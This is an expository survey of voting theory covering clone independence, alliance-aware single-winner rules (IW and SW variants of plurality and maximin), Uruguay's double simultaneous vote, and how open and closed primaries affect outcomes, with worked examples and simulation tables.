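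Under a rule that is independent of clones, a candidate with these preferences never gains by dropping out, whatever the others do. If a1 leaves, no clone set that a1 belonged to can go from losing to winning, so the new winner can't be closer to a1 than the old one. In 2001 Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton showed that if candidates may have any preferences about their rivals, only a dictatorship both respects unanimous first choices and never gives a candidate a reason to withdraw. Tying candidates' preferences to the clone sets avoids that result. But this assumption isn't always plausible. Two extremists from opposite ends of politics are clones if every voter ranks them in the last two places, but neither would be pleased to see the other win.

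Candidates may also find it hard to see that running is safe. Under instant runoff, a1 might compare the worst outcome of running with the best outcome of withdrawing. If a1 runs and b withdraws, c wins. If a1 withdraws and everyone else runs, a2 wins. A nervous candidate might take this as a reason to withdraw, but it isn't one, because b runs in one case and not in the other.

A composition-consistent rule can remove this worry. Officials can run the tree algorithm and wait until the clone set containing a1 and a2 has won before asking them whether they want to stand. For a1, the worst result of running is then a2's victory, which is also the best result of withdrawing. For the same reason, the ballot could list clone sets by party name and leave the choice within the winning set to a later vote, provided all voters take part in both votes and keep the same rankings.

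### When one voter separates the clones

All these guarantees require every voter to rank the clones together. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, looked for pairs of clones in 1,070 Scottish council elections, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate, and found none, even among candidates from the same party. Clones are more common in small votes. Of 2,581 votes in which five people each ranked four AI-written statements, 36.5% had a pair of clones.

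A single voter can remove the protection. Suppose 50 voters rank a, b, c, another 50 rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. Candidate a beats each rival by 51 to 50. If a withdraws, c beats b by 51 to 50, even though all but the last voter rank a and b next to each other. If the last voter had ranked a, b, c instead, a and b would have been clones, and b would have won after a withdrew.

No rule that uses majority voting for two candidates can satisfy independence of clones if we extend it to pairs that only one voter in 101 separates. In this example, if a wins, its near-clone b should win after a withdraws, but c beats b. If b wins, its near-clone c should win after b withdraws, but a beats c. If c wins, its near-clone b should win after c withdraws, but a beats b.

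Delemazure suggests that this demand may be too strong, since the last voter ranks a first and b last and can hardly regard them as interchangeable. A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can withdraw without changing whether one of them wins or which outsider wins. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail even this, however few voters separate the pair. For instant runoff, his construction gives this profile with 101 voters:

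| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 24 | a, b, c, d |
| 24 | b, a, c, d |
| 24 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters separate a and b. Instant runoff removes d, then c, and elects a over b. If b withdraws, the rule removes c first, and d beats a by 51 to 50. If a withdraws, d beats b by the same score. One of the pair wins only if both run, contrary to the usual advice to unite behind one candidate.

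Every Condorcet-consistent rule meets the weaker requirement when there is a Condorcet winner. At least one of any two near-clones is then a loser, and removing a loser doesn't stop the Condorcet winner from beating everyone who remains. Nearly all the public elections in the collections of real ballots have a Condorcet winner. Delemazure extends the result to elections without tied contests whose Smith set has at most three members, for rules that always elect from the Smith set and ignore everyone outside it, such as ranked pairs and Schulze.

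In the Scottish data, he also tested the stronger requirement on pairs of candidates separated by at most 20% of the voters. Nearly all of these pairs were from the same party. Instant runoff and ranked pairs met the requirement for 94% of them, and plurality and Borda for 84%. Independence of clones therefore seems somewhat useful even where there are no exact clones. But many pairs from the same party are separated by more than 20% of the voters. In the average Scottish election, 24% of the voters who ranked everyone put another candidate between even the closest pair.

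## Parties and alliances: two conflicting answers to who should represent the winning side

Candidates from the same party are rarely exact clones, because some voters rank an opponent between them. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented presidential election. Party A runs Adam, who is popular with its own voters, and Alice, who is closer to the centre. Party B runs only Bob.

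| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 46% | Adam, Alice, Bob |
| 5% | Alice, Bob, Adam |
| 43% | Bob, Alice, Adam |
| 6% | Bob, Adam, Alice |

Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49, Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46, and Adam beats Alice by 52 to 48. Nobody has more than half the first-place votes and the head-to-head results form a cycle, so majority and Condorcet consistency both allow any of the three to win.

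Most familiar rules elect Bob. He wins under plurality with 49% of first places. Instant runoff eliminates Alice, and her votes pass to him. Maximin elects him because his worst head-to-head result is 49, against 48 for Alice and 46 for Adam. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule also elect him. Borda gives him 103 points, against 99 for Alice and 98 for Adam. Inverse plurality instead elects Alice, whom only 6% rank last.

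Yet if Adam withdrew, Alice would beat Bob. A losing candidate whose presence changes the winner is called a spoiler. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because 5% of the voters rank Bob between Alice and Adam. A party primary wouldn't help either, since Adam would win it.

### Telling the rule who the allies are

Pierczyński and Szufa propose giving the voting rule a list of alliances along with the ballots. There are at least two alliances, and every candidate belongs to exactly one, though an alliance can consist of a single candidate. Candidates in the same alliance are allies, and all others are opponents. Voters still rank individual candidates in any order, regardless of alliance. The rule always returns a single winner, using a fixed method to break ties.

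They call such a rule basic if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Ally-no-harm:** if an alliance loses, it would also have lost without any one of its members.
- **Resistance to alliance-splitting:** if a losing alliance splits in two, the winner stays the same.
- **Alliance monotonicity:** if a voter moves a member of the winning alliance up, that alliance still wins.
- **Independence of similar allies:** two allies are similar if no voter ranks an opponent between them. If one of them withdraws, their alliance still wins if it won before. If it lost before, the winner stays the same.

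The first axiom rules out Bob. Party A wins through Alice when Adam doesn't run, so it must also win when he does. The second axiom stops a rule from using the list of alliances for other purposes, such as favouring alliances of a certain size. The fourth axiom prevents a party from turning a loss into a win by nominating copies of a candidate. Similar allies differ from clones because other allies may come between them on a ballot, and because they can never be opponents, as clones can.

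All four axioms concern which alliance wins, not which of its members should take the seat. Alliance monotonicity even allows a winning candidate to lose the seat to an ally when a voter ranks that candidate higher.

A natural way to build a basic rule is to extend a familiar one, so that both give the same result when every candidate stands alone. This is impossible for instant runoff, Copeland's rule and every scoring rule except plurality. Instant runoff fails because moving a winner up can make that candidate lose, which violates alliance monotonicity when every candidate stands alone. Suppose 39 voters rank a, b, c, 35 rank b, c, a, and 26 rank c, a, b. Instant runoff removes c and elects a. If ten of the 35 voters move a to the top, b has 25 first places and is removed instead, and c beats a 51 to 49.

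For scoring rules, the proof starts with two voters who rank two candidates in opposite orders. The candidates tie, and we call the tie-break winner a and the other b. A third candidate, b2, is then added directly below b on both ballots. If second place is worth more than last place, b now has more points than a and wins. If b and b2 then form an alliance, the alliance must win, because if a won, splitting the losing alliance would have to leave a the winner, yet b wins when all three stand alone. Since b and b2 are similar, the alliance must still win after b2 withdraws, which contradicts a's victory in the original election.

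Plurality avoids this problem because b2 gets no first places. Maximin avoids it because b2 doesn't change the result between a and b. Pierczyński and Szufa therefore build their rules on plurality and maximin.

### Two answers in one election

Their second example has 100 voters and three candidates. Here a1 and a2 are allies, and b is their opponent.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
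| 3 | a1, b, a2 |
| 37 | b, a1, a2 |
| 11 | b, a2, a1 |
| 49 | a2, a1, b |

No candidate has more than 49 of the 100 first places, so there is no majority winner. There is no Condorcet winner either, because a1 beats b by 52 to 48, b beats a2 by 51 to 49, and a2 beats a1 by 60 to 40. Majority and Condorcet consistency therefore don't restrict who wins. But ally-no-harm requires one of the two allies, a1 or a2, to win, because a1 would beat b if a2 withdrew.

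One answer is a1, because a1 beats the opponent and a2 doesn't. On this view, a win over an opponent counts for more than a win over an ally. The other answer is a2, who would win under both plurality and maximin if there were no alliances. The list of alliances is meant to ensure that the right side wins. Here that side would win without the list, so the list shouldn't change which of the side's members is elected.

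Pierczyński and Szufa turn each answer into a principle:

- A candidate is a **solitary winner** if there are two alliances and the candidate would win if all their allies withdrew. Solitary winner consistency requires the rule to elect a solitary winner if there is one.
- A candidate is an **independent winner** if they would win after leaving their alliance and running alone, with their former allies still in the race. Independent winner consistency requires the rule to elect the independent winner if there is one.

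Both definitions depend on the voting rule. Under a basic Condorcet-consistent rule, the solitary winners are exactly the candidates who beat every opponent head-to-head, so there may be several or none.

There can be at most one independent winner under a basic rule. Suppose x and y are both independent winners. Each one's alliance must win the original election, because splitting a losing alliance can't make one of its members win. So x and y are allies. If x leaves, x wins and the alliance that still contains y loses, so x still wins if y leaves too. By the same argument with x and y swapped, y wins the election in which both have left, which is a contradiction.

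There may also be no independent winner. In the first example, neither Adam nor Alice would win alone under plurality or maximin, since Bob wins when nobody has allies. The independent winner principle therefore doesn't determine which of them should win, whereas the solitary winner principle requires that Alice win.

In the 100-voter election, the two principles favour different groups of voters. The 52 voters who rank one of the allies first prefer a2 to a1 by 49 to 3, while b's 48 supporters prefer a1 by 37 to 11. Someone who thinks a side should choose its own representative will prefer a2. One argument for a1 is that opponents like a1 better. Another concerns the majority that, whoever wins, would have preferred someone else. If a1 wins, that majority is the 60 voters who prefer a1's own ally. If a2 wins, it is the 51 voters who prefer b, so the losing side can point out that a majority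 preferred its candidate.

The solitary winner principle also departs from Condorcet's approach to cycles, which was to disregard the smallest win. Here that is b's two-vote win over a2, so his approach would elect a2. The solitary winner principle instead disregards a2's win over a1, the largest of the three, because a1 and a2 are allies.

### Why no rule can satisfy both

The conflict isn't specific to plurality and maximin. Pierczyński and Szufa prove that no deterministic basic rule can satisfy both principles if it follows the majority between two candidates. Their proof uses the standard three-voter cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a:

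1. Suppose first that everyone stands alone. The rule has to elect someone, and since each candidate is in the same position in the cycle, we can call the winner a.
2. Now let a and b form an alliance against c. If c won, splitting the losing alliance would have to leave c the winner, but a wins when everyone stands alone. So either a or b must win.
3. If a left the alliance, everyone would stand alone again and a would win. So a is the independent winner.
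4. If b withdrew, c would beat a by 2 to 1. If a withdrew, b would beat c by 2 to 1. So b is the only solitary winner.

One principle requires a and the other requires b. The proof doesn't depend on the margins being equal. In any three-candidate cycle, the winner beats one rival and loses to the other. If the winner forms an alliance with the rival they beat, the ally beats the remaining candidate but the winner loses to that candidate, so the two principles conflict. The 100-voter election has this pattern, with a2 as the winner and a1 as the ally. The first example doesn't, because Bob, who wins when everyone stands alone, has no ally.

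Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the principles can conflict only when there is no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner would win without their allies and also after leaving the alliance, so electing that candidate satisfies both principles.

### When opponents split their own vote

Solitary winner consistency applies only to two alliances because, with more, a candidate might qualify through luck. The full version of the paper by Pierczyński and Szufa has an example in which a1 and a2 are allies, while b and c each stand alone:

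| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 5 | c, a1, b, a2 |
| 3 | b, a2, c, a1 |
| 1 | a2, b, c, a1 |
| 1 | a2, b, a1, c |

Ally a1 beats b by 10 to 5 but loses to c by 9 to 6, and ally a2 beats c by 10 to 5 but loses to b by 8 to 7. If a2 withdrew, the other three would form a cycle, and maximin would elect a1. If a1 withdrew, b would beat both a2 and c. A version of the principle without the two-alliance limit would therefore require a1 to win.

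But suppose the five voters in the first row swap b and c. If a2 withdrew, c would now beat both a1 and b. If a1 withdrew, maximin would elect a2. The wider principle would therefore require a2, although nobody has changed how they rank a1 or a2 against any other candidate. The choice between a1 and a2 would depend entirely on whether b beats c. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) makes a related point, that a party often has no single best candidate because each candidate's chances depend on whom the other parties nominate.

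The wider principle is also incompatible with the basic axioms for any rule that extends plurality, maximin or the Schulze rule. For plurality, the proof uses 100 voters, with a1 and a2 as allies again:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | a1, a2, b, c, d |
| 35 | a1, b, c, d, a2 |
| 10 | c, b, d, a1, a2 |
| 10 | c, d, b, a1, a2 |
| 35 | a2, d, c, b, a1 |

If b and c are allies, a1 would win without a2, but a2 would lose without a1, because 55 voters rank c above both a2 and d. So the wider principle requires a1 to win. If c allies with d instead, only a2 would win without its ally, because 55 voters rank c above both a1 and b, so the principle requires a2 to win. But the alliance of a1 and a2 wins in both cases, and resistance to alliance-splitting means that regrouping the losers can't change the winner.

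The narrower principle still constrains the result in some cases when there are several alliances. If a candidate would be a solitary winner against all the opponents united in one alliance, the rule must also elect such a candidate when the opponents are divided, because splitting the losing side can't change the result.

### Four rules

The rules that Pierczyński and Szufa propose start by ignoring competition between allies. A candidate's alliance-aware plurality score is the number of ballots that rank the candidate above every opponent. The alliance-aware maximin score is the candidate's worst head-to-head result against an opponent. There are two versions of each rule, one for each principle:

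- **IW-plurality and IW-maximin** find the candidate with the highest alliance-aware score, and that candidate's alliance wins. The seat then goes to the member of the alliance with the highest ordinary score, calculated with all candidates still in the race.
- **SW-plurality and SW-maximin** keep only the candidates whose alliance-aware score is more than half the number of voters. They then calculate ordinary scores among those candidates and elect the highest. If nobody has more than half, they elect the candidate with the highest alliance-aware score.

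Both versions always choose the same alliance, because two opponents can't each be ranked above the other by more than half the voters. The versions can differ only in which member they elect.

In both examples, the plurality and maximin versions of the alliance-aware score happen to be equal:

| Candidate | Alliance-aware score | First places | Ordinary maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 46 | 46 | 46 |
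| **Alice** | 51 | 5 | 48 |
| **Bob** | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| **a1** | 52 | 3 | 40 |
| **a2** | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| **b** | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Alice's score wins the first election for Party A, and a1's score wins the second for the two allies. The rules then elect the following candidates:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Majority-consistent | Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IW-plurality | Adam | a2 | Yes | No |
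| IW-maximin | Alice | a2 | Yes | Yes |
| SW-plurality | Alice | a1 | Yes | No |
| SW-maximin | Alice | a1 | Yes | Yes |

All four rules are majority-consistent. A majority winner ranks above every opponent on more than half the ballots, so that candidate's alliance wins, and the candidate also has the highest ordinary score within it. The same argument shows that the two maximin versions elect every Condorcet winner. The plurality versions can't be Condorcet-consistent, because they are the same as plurality when no candidate has allies.

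IW-plurality's choice of Adam is hard to defend. Party A wins only because 51% of the voters prefer Alice to Bob, but the seat goes to Adam, who loses to Bob by 54 to 46. Something similar would have happened in Alaska's special election of August 2022 if the two Republicans had been declared allies. Begich's support against Peltola would have won the election for the Republicans, but IW-plurality would have given the seat to Palin, who had more first-place votes than Begich but lost head-to-head to both rivals. The other three rules would have elected Begich, the Condorcet winner, assuming that voters cast the same ballots.

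Another example from Pierczyński and Szufa shows how much the choice of rule can matter within an alliance. Four candidates, a1 to a4, are allies, while b and c stand alone:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | b, a2, a4, a3, a1, c |
| 35 | a1, a2, a4, a3, b, c |
| 5 | a2, a1, a4, a3, b, c |
| 30 | a3, c, a4, b, a2, a1 |

The alliance wins under every rule, but each rule elects a different member. IW-plurality elects a1, who has the most first places. IW-maximin elects a2, who beats all three allies. SW-plurality elects a3, the only candidate above both opponents on more than half the ballots. SW-maximin elects a4, who passes the first round along with a3 and then beats a3 by 70 to 30. Both IW winners lose to b by 60 to 40, while both SW winners beat b by 70 to 30.

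Pierczyński and Szufa list solitary winner consistency among the properties of SW-plurality, but the rule can violate it when nobody has more than half in the first round. Suppose a1 and a2 are allies against b1 and b2:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 15 | a1, a2, b1, b2 |
| 25 | a1, b1, b2, a2 |
| 30 | b1, a1, b2, a2 |
| 30 | a2, b2, a1, b1 |

Candidate a2 ranks above both opponents on 45 ballots, a1 on 40 and b1 on 30, so SW-plurality elects a2. But a2 would lose if a1 withdrew, since 55 voters prefer each opponent to a2. If a2 withdrew, a1 would win with 40 ballots to 30 for each opponent. So a1 is the only solitary winner and should have been elected. The proof compares a solitary winner's score with the opponents' scores but leaves out the allies' scores.

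The result is especially bad because a1 beats everyone by 70 to 30 and a2 loses to everyone. Ordinary plurality and IW-plurality both elect a1. SW-maximin avoids this problem because, with two alliances, a solitary winner always has more than half the votes against every opponent.

### The double simultaneous vote

Uruguay used an alliance-aware rule for presidential elections long before these proposals. Under the double simultaneous vote, which it adopted in 1910, each voter casts one ballot for both a party and one of its candidates. The party with the most votes wins, and its candidate with the most votes takes office. According to Buquet's *El doble voto simultáneo* (2003), the rule was meant to keep a party from losing the election because of internal divisions. Uruguay last elected a president this way in 1994, and a constitutional reform in 1996 limited each party to one presidential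 candidate.

If people vote for their favourite, this rule also satisfies all four basic axioms. When a losing party's candidate withdraws, that party's total can't rise and no other party's total can fall, so the party still loses. Splitting a losing party leaves the winning party ahead. If a similar ally withdraws, all their votes stay with the party, and moving a candidate up on a ballot never takes a vote away from their party. The rule satisfies independent winner consistency because anyone who could win alone has more votes than all their former allies together, and so also comes first within the party.

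Unlike IW-plurality, the double simultaneous vote adds up the first choices of all the party's candidates, whether or not their supporters like the other candidates. Suppose 30 voters rank a1, b, a2, 25 rank a2, b, a1, and 45 rank b first. If a1 and a2 belong to the same party, it has 55 votes and a1 wins, although 70 voters prefer b to a1. IW-plurality elects b, because only 30 voters rank a1 above b and only 25 rank a2 above b. The encyclopedia article *Uruguay, Electoral System* reports that critics of the Uruguayan system complained that it turned parties into "vote cooperatives".

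Buquet thinks that this criticism should be directed at parties that accept such different factions. He explains that the system is based on the idea that even the worst candidate of a voter's own party is better than the best candidate of another. If this is true of every voter, nobody's vote can help elect someone they like less than another party's candidate. But a few exceptions are enough to make this happen, as the first example shows. Party A has 51% of the first choices and Adam leads within the party, so the double simultaneous vote elects him. The 5% who voted for Alice have helped elect their last choice. If they had voted for Bob, whom they prefer to Adam, Bob would have won. They have the same reason to misreport under IW-plurality. In the Alaskan election, 19,119 voters ranked one of the Republicans first and Peltola second.

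The most popular individual candidate can also lose, as happened twice in Uruguay. In 1971, the centrist Wilson Ferreira of the National Party won about 60,000 more votes than the right-wing Juan Bordaberry, but Bordaberry became president because the Colorado Party's candidates had more votes in total. In 1994, the left-wing Tabaré Vázquez won more votes than Julio Sanguinetti, the Colorado candidate who became president. Buquet says the first result helped discredit the political system, while the second passed almost unnoticed. He attributes the difference to the political crisis that led to the 1973 coup.

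He recommends a variant used in the Argentine province of Chubut. If the leading candidate of the leading party isn't also the most popular individual candidate, those two go to a runoff. This protects voters from an unpopular winner, but it allows spoilers again. In the first example, Adam and Bob would go to the runoff, and Bob would win by 54 to 46. If Adam withdrew, Alice would lead both counts with 51% and win outright.

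IW-plurality needs only slightly more information than the Uruguayan ballot. Voters mark their favourite and any of that candidate's allies whom they rank above every opponent. Adam's supporters would mark both Adam and Alice, while Alice's supporters would mark only Alice. SW-plurality can be held in two rounds. In the first, voters mark all the candidates in one alliance whom they prefer to every opponent. Candidates marked by more than half the voters go on to the second round, where each voter chooses one of them. If nobody qualifies, the candidate with the most marks wins.

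### When candidates choose their own allies

Pierczyński and Szufa recommend the IW rules if candidates can predict the result, choose their alliances strategically and run alone without a disadvantage. If membership is fixed, they think the SW rules give more intuitive results. They don't model how candidates would behave, but the 100-voter election can be used to test this advice.

Under the SW rules, a2 loses to a1 but would win after leaving the alliance. Under the IW rules, a2 wins either way and has no reason to leave, so these rules help keep alliances together. However, a2 would need very accurate polls to be sure of gaining by leaving. If one of a2's supporters moved b to the top, b would beat an independent a2 by 49 first places to 48, and maximin would also elect b. If a2 had stayed, a1 would still have won the seat for the alliance under the SW rules. A candidate who cares about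 their side winning might well stay, even under a rule that gives them some reason to leave.

The advice is mainly about leaving an alliance, but candidates can also gain by joining one. The next table shows who wins with the same 100 ballots when different pairs declare an alliance:

| Declared allies | IW rules elect | SW rules elect |
|---|---|---|
| None | a2 | a2 |
| a1 and a2 | a2 | a1 |
| a2 and b | a2 | a2 |
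| a1 and b | b | b |

Under the SW rules, each of the three candidates wins by allying with the candidate who beats them, because the rules then ignore that defeat. The same is true in every three-candidate cycle, so whoever controls the list of alliances can choose the winner.

The IW rules are less sensitive, but the seat still passes from a2 to b if a1 joins b. Officials would find it hard to reject this alliance as a sham, since 89 of the 100 voters rank a1 and b next to each other, compared with 97 for a1 and a2.

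The basic axioms even give losing alliances a reason to merge. If the merged alliance still loses, resistance to alliance-splitting means the winner is the same as before. If it wins, at least one of its members has gained. So losing alliances risk nothing by merging, except that they might alienate supporters or compromise their principles.

The theory doesn't yet explain how alliances form. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026), which studies how parties pick their nominees, also takes the division into parties as given. In the full version of their paper, Pierczyński and Szufa allow alliances within alliances, such as factions of a party that belongs to a coalition. The IW rules then choose the winning coalition first, then a party within it, then a faction within that party. They leave open how to handle alliances that overlap in other ways,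 such as when a candidate belongs to two rival groups.

Condorcet consistency limits how much alliances can affect the result. The two maximin versions elect a Condorcet winner whatever alliances the candidates declare, so a strategic alliance can work only when there is no such winner, which is rare in public elections. The plurality versions guarantee this only for a majority winner. In Alaska, where there was a Condorcet winner but no majority winner, declaring the two Republicans allies would have been enough to take the seat from Peltola under either plurality version.

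## Choosing one nominee before the election

Most parties choose one of their members to nominate before the general election. According to *Democracy Reform Primer Series*, American parties have almost always done this for major offices since the country adopted the Australian ballot, a secret ballot printed by the government. They have picked their nominees through committees, caucuses, conventions and primary elections.

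If only two parties nominate candidates, the general election is a two-way race, and plurality, Borda, instant runoff and every Condorcet-consistent rule elect whoever gets more votes. The choice of rule then matters only in the primaries, where the result also depends on who may vote.

### How a primary can pick the loser

In a closed primary, only the party's supporters vote. In an open primary, as we use the term here, every voter takes part in every party's primary. (American "open" primaries usually let each voter take part in only one.)

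The choice between a closed and an open primary would have mattered in Alaska's special election of August 2022. If everyone who ranked a Republican first had voted in a closed Republican primary, Palin would have beaten Begich by 58,973 votes to 53,810 and then lost to Peltola, as she did in the actual final round. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet-consistent rule couldn't have elected him in the general election because he wouldn't have been on the ballot. In an open primary, he would have beaten Palin by 37,599 votes and then beaten Peltola.

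An open primary that uses a Condorcet-consistent rule never eliminates a Condorcet winner, because that candidate beats every party colleague head-to-head among all voters. If the general election also uses such a rule, the Condorcet winner wins it, however many parties there are.

Without a Condorcet winner, even an open primary can choose a nominee who loses when another candidate from the same party would have won. In the invented election with Adam, Alice and Bob, Party A nominates Adam whether its primary is closed or open. He loses to Bob, but Alice would have beaten Bob. Adam's majority in the open primary depends on the 6% of voters who rank Bob first and Adam second.

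Open primaries also give opponents a reason to vote insincerely. In Alaska, 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich second. If 18,800 of them had voted for Palin in an open primary, she would have won the nomination by one vote, and Peltola would have won the seat. These voters could have seen this from good polls, but a voter's best strategy is not always so easy to find. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) shows that finding it is NP-complete when primaries precede the general election.

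### How often parties pick the wrong nominee

Pierczyński and Szufa simulated 1,000 elections under each of four models. Every election had 10 candidates, 101 voters and two alliances. In the first model, every ranking is equally likely and candidates join alliances at random. In the others, voters, candidates and alliances have random positions on a line, in a square or in a cube. Each candidate joins the nearer alliance, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest.

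Each alliance held a primary, and the two winners met in the general election. The table shows how often the losing alliance would have won with a different nominee.

| Rule and primary | Random rankings | Cube | Square | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, open | 45.6% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Plurality, closed | 49.3% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| Maximin, open | 35.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
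| Maximin, closed | 40.2% | 11.3% | 17.7% | 67.1% |

The 0.0% follows from the median voter theorem, which guarantees a Condorcet winner here. That candidate wins an open maximin primary, and nobody in the other alliance can beat them. With random rankings, about half of all ten-candidate elections have no Condorcet winner, and open maximin primaries fail only in those elections.

Open plurality primaries also do well on a line. Voters across the border from an alliance all prefer its candidate closest to the border, so each alliance tends to nominate that candidate, who is usually the best choice for the losing alliance.

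Closed primaries move the nominees further apart. Suppose there are many voters and candidates, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the border between the two alliances is at 1/2. The alliances' median supporters are at 1/4 and 3/4, so maximin nominates candidates near those points. But the median of the whole electorate is at 1/2, so the losing alliance would have won if it had nominated someone closer to the centre.

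If the border is at a point t to the right of 1/2, the nominees are near t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the left alliance wins. The right alliance could have won with a candidate just beyond the border if t − 1/2 is less than (1 − t)/2, that is, if t is less than 2/3. By symmetry, closed primaries fail whenever the border is between 1/3 and 2/3. In the simulations, the border is halfway between two random points, so the probability of this is 5/9, or 55.6%.

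We would expect a lower rate with only a few candidates, because an alliance may have nobody near the border, so the 67.1% for ten candidates is suspicious. Pierczyński and Szufa's appendix reports 31.7% for eight candidates and 36.6% for twelve, and chance would typically move such figures by only one or two points. The rate for ten is probably about a third too.

The winners' average Borda scores suggest a possible explanation. These scores count all ten candidates, so the highest possible score is 909 and the average candidate gets 454.5.

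| Rule | Line | Square | Cube | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no primary | 474.1 | 523.8 | 564.0 | 480.8 |
| Plurality, open primary | 580.5 | 595.6 | 616.6 | 490.3 |
| Plurality, closed primary | 525.8 | 551.6 | 588.9 | 486.5 |
| IW-plurality | 493.6 | 532.1 | 568.1 | 478.9 |
| SW-plurality | 580.8 | 607.9 | 626.1 | 483.9 |
| Maximin, no primary | 581.6 | 631.1 | 643.8 | 498.5 |
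| Maximin, open primary | 581.6 | 631.1 | 643.8 | 497.0 |
| Maximin, closed primary | 515.0 | 605.0 | 628.7 | 492.0 |
| IW-maximin | 581.6 | 631.0 | 643.9 | 497.9 |
| SW-maximin | 581.6 | 631.1 | 643.8 | 496.4 |

On a line with ten candidates, open plurality primaries score almost as well as maximin (580.5 against 581.6). With twelve candidates, the gap is much larger (674.7 against 711.5). Since these primaries favour candidates near the border, they can nearly match maximin only if the border is near the centre. The ten-candidate elections may therefore have had unusually central borders, and closed primaries fail most often when the border is central.

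Both kinds of primary raise plurality's score in every model, while closed primaries lower maximin's. Among the alliance-aware rules, which need no primary, both maximin versions score within about two points of ordinary maximin, and SW-plurality always scores higher than plurality. Pierczyński and Szufa describe the experiments only as sanity checks, because they had no real ballots with both complete rankings and alliances.

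### Primaries against direct elections

*Primarily about primaries* (Borodin, Lev and colleagues, 2024) compares closed primaries with direct elections, in which all candidates run at once. In its model, voters and candidates have positions in a space of opinions, and the best candidate has the smallest total distance to all voters. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's.

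In one of the paper's examples, voters are on a line from 0 to 1, with 24 at 0, 26 just below 0.5, 23 just above 0.5 and 27 at 1. The voters below 0.5 form one party and the rest form the other. Candidates a, b, c and d are at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. In a direct election under plurality, d wins with 27 votes, and d's total distance from the voters is 46% above the minimum. With primaries, b beats a by 26 to 24 and d beats c by 27 to 23. Candidate b then wins the general election against d by 73 to 27, and b's total distance is 2% above the minimum.

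When very few people vote in a primary, the election's winner can be much farther from the voters overall than a candidate who lost the primary. In a variation on another of their examples, one party has a single voter, at 0, and two candidates, one at 0 and one just below 1. The other party has 100 voters at 1, but its only candidate is slightly beyond 2. The single voter nominates the candidate at 0, and the other 100 voters then elect that candidate because their own party's is even farther away. The winner's total distance from the voters is 100, while the total for the candidate just below 1 is little more than 1. With more voters at 1, the ratio between these totals can grow without limit.

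Borodin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if both parties are large. Suppose each party has at least a share α of the voters, and the rule has distortion φ. Then the distortion with primaries is at most

3(1 − α + φ)/α.

The proof first compares a party's nominee with its best candidate. The rule limits how much worse the nominee can be for the party's own voters. The other voters had no say, but each of them can be farther from the nominee than from the best candidate by at most the distance between the two candidates. That distance can be large only if the primary voters were, on average, far from at least one of the two. Together, these limits give the factor (1 − α + φ)/α. The factor of 3 comes from the general election, where the majority's choice between two nominees can have up to three times the total distance of the other.

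This guarantee is weak. When voters and candidates are positioned on a line, Condorcet-consistent rules have a distortion of at most 3 in direct elections, but the bound for primaries with two equal parties is 21. That bound rules out the worst outcomes but gives no reason to hold a primary. If the parties' positions can overlap, Borodin and colleagues show that primaries can't improve the worst case, provided we allow one extra candidate. If the parties occupy separate parts of the line, primaries can greatly reduce distortion, but the proof uses a rule invented for the purpose, which elects an extreme candidate when the ballots follow a particular pattern.

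The average results are more informative. Borodin and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections under each of 208 combinations of conditions. By default, there were 500 voters and 50 candidates in a four-dimensional space. They assigned party membership either by dividing the space between the parties or at random. The table shows the number of combinations in which one system gave a significantly lower average distortion.

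| Rule and parties | Primaries better | Direct better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, separate | 183 | 7 | 18 |
| Plurality, random | 203 | 0 | 5 |
| Instant runoff, separate | 8 | 178 | 22 |
| Instant runoff, random | 152 | 13 | 48 |
| Borda, separate | 2 | 202 | 4 |
| Borda, random | 8 | 179 | 21 |
| Maximin or Copeland, separate | 0 | 207 | 1 |
| Maximin or Copeland, random | 0 | 208 | 0 |

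(The published counts for instant runoff with random parties add up to 213, so at least one of them is wrong.)

Primaries help plurality because a candidate with a small cluster of supporters can win a crowded direct election but is less likely to beat the other party's nominee. Under Condorcet-consistent rules, primaries do harm because a party can eliminate the Condorcet winner in its primary. With separate parties, distortion tended to rise as the parties became more equal in size, especially under these rules. This fits the calculation for voters on a line, where closed primaries fail when the border is near the centre.

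### When the other parties are choosing too

Parties can also choose nominees by looking at polls of the whole electorate. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) mentions that Poland's Civic Platform replaced its primary winner, Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska, with Rafał Trzaskowski after her support fell before the 2020 presidential election. The paper also cites Kamala Harris, who replaced Joe Biden in 2024 and, like Trzaskowski, lost the election.

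Since a party's best nominee can depend on whom its opponents nominate, even perfect polls may not settle the choice. Pierczyński and Szufa give an example with two parties that have two candidates each:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | b2, a1, b1, a2 |
| 2 | a2, b2, a1, b1 |
| 3 | b1, a1, a2, b2 |

Here a1 beats b1, b1 beats a2, a2 beats b2, and b2 beats a1, each by 2 to 1. Whichever pair the parties nominate, the losing party would have won with its other candidate. There is therefore no Nash equilibrium, a pair of nominees where neither party could do better by changing only its own.

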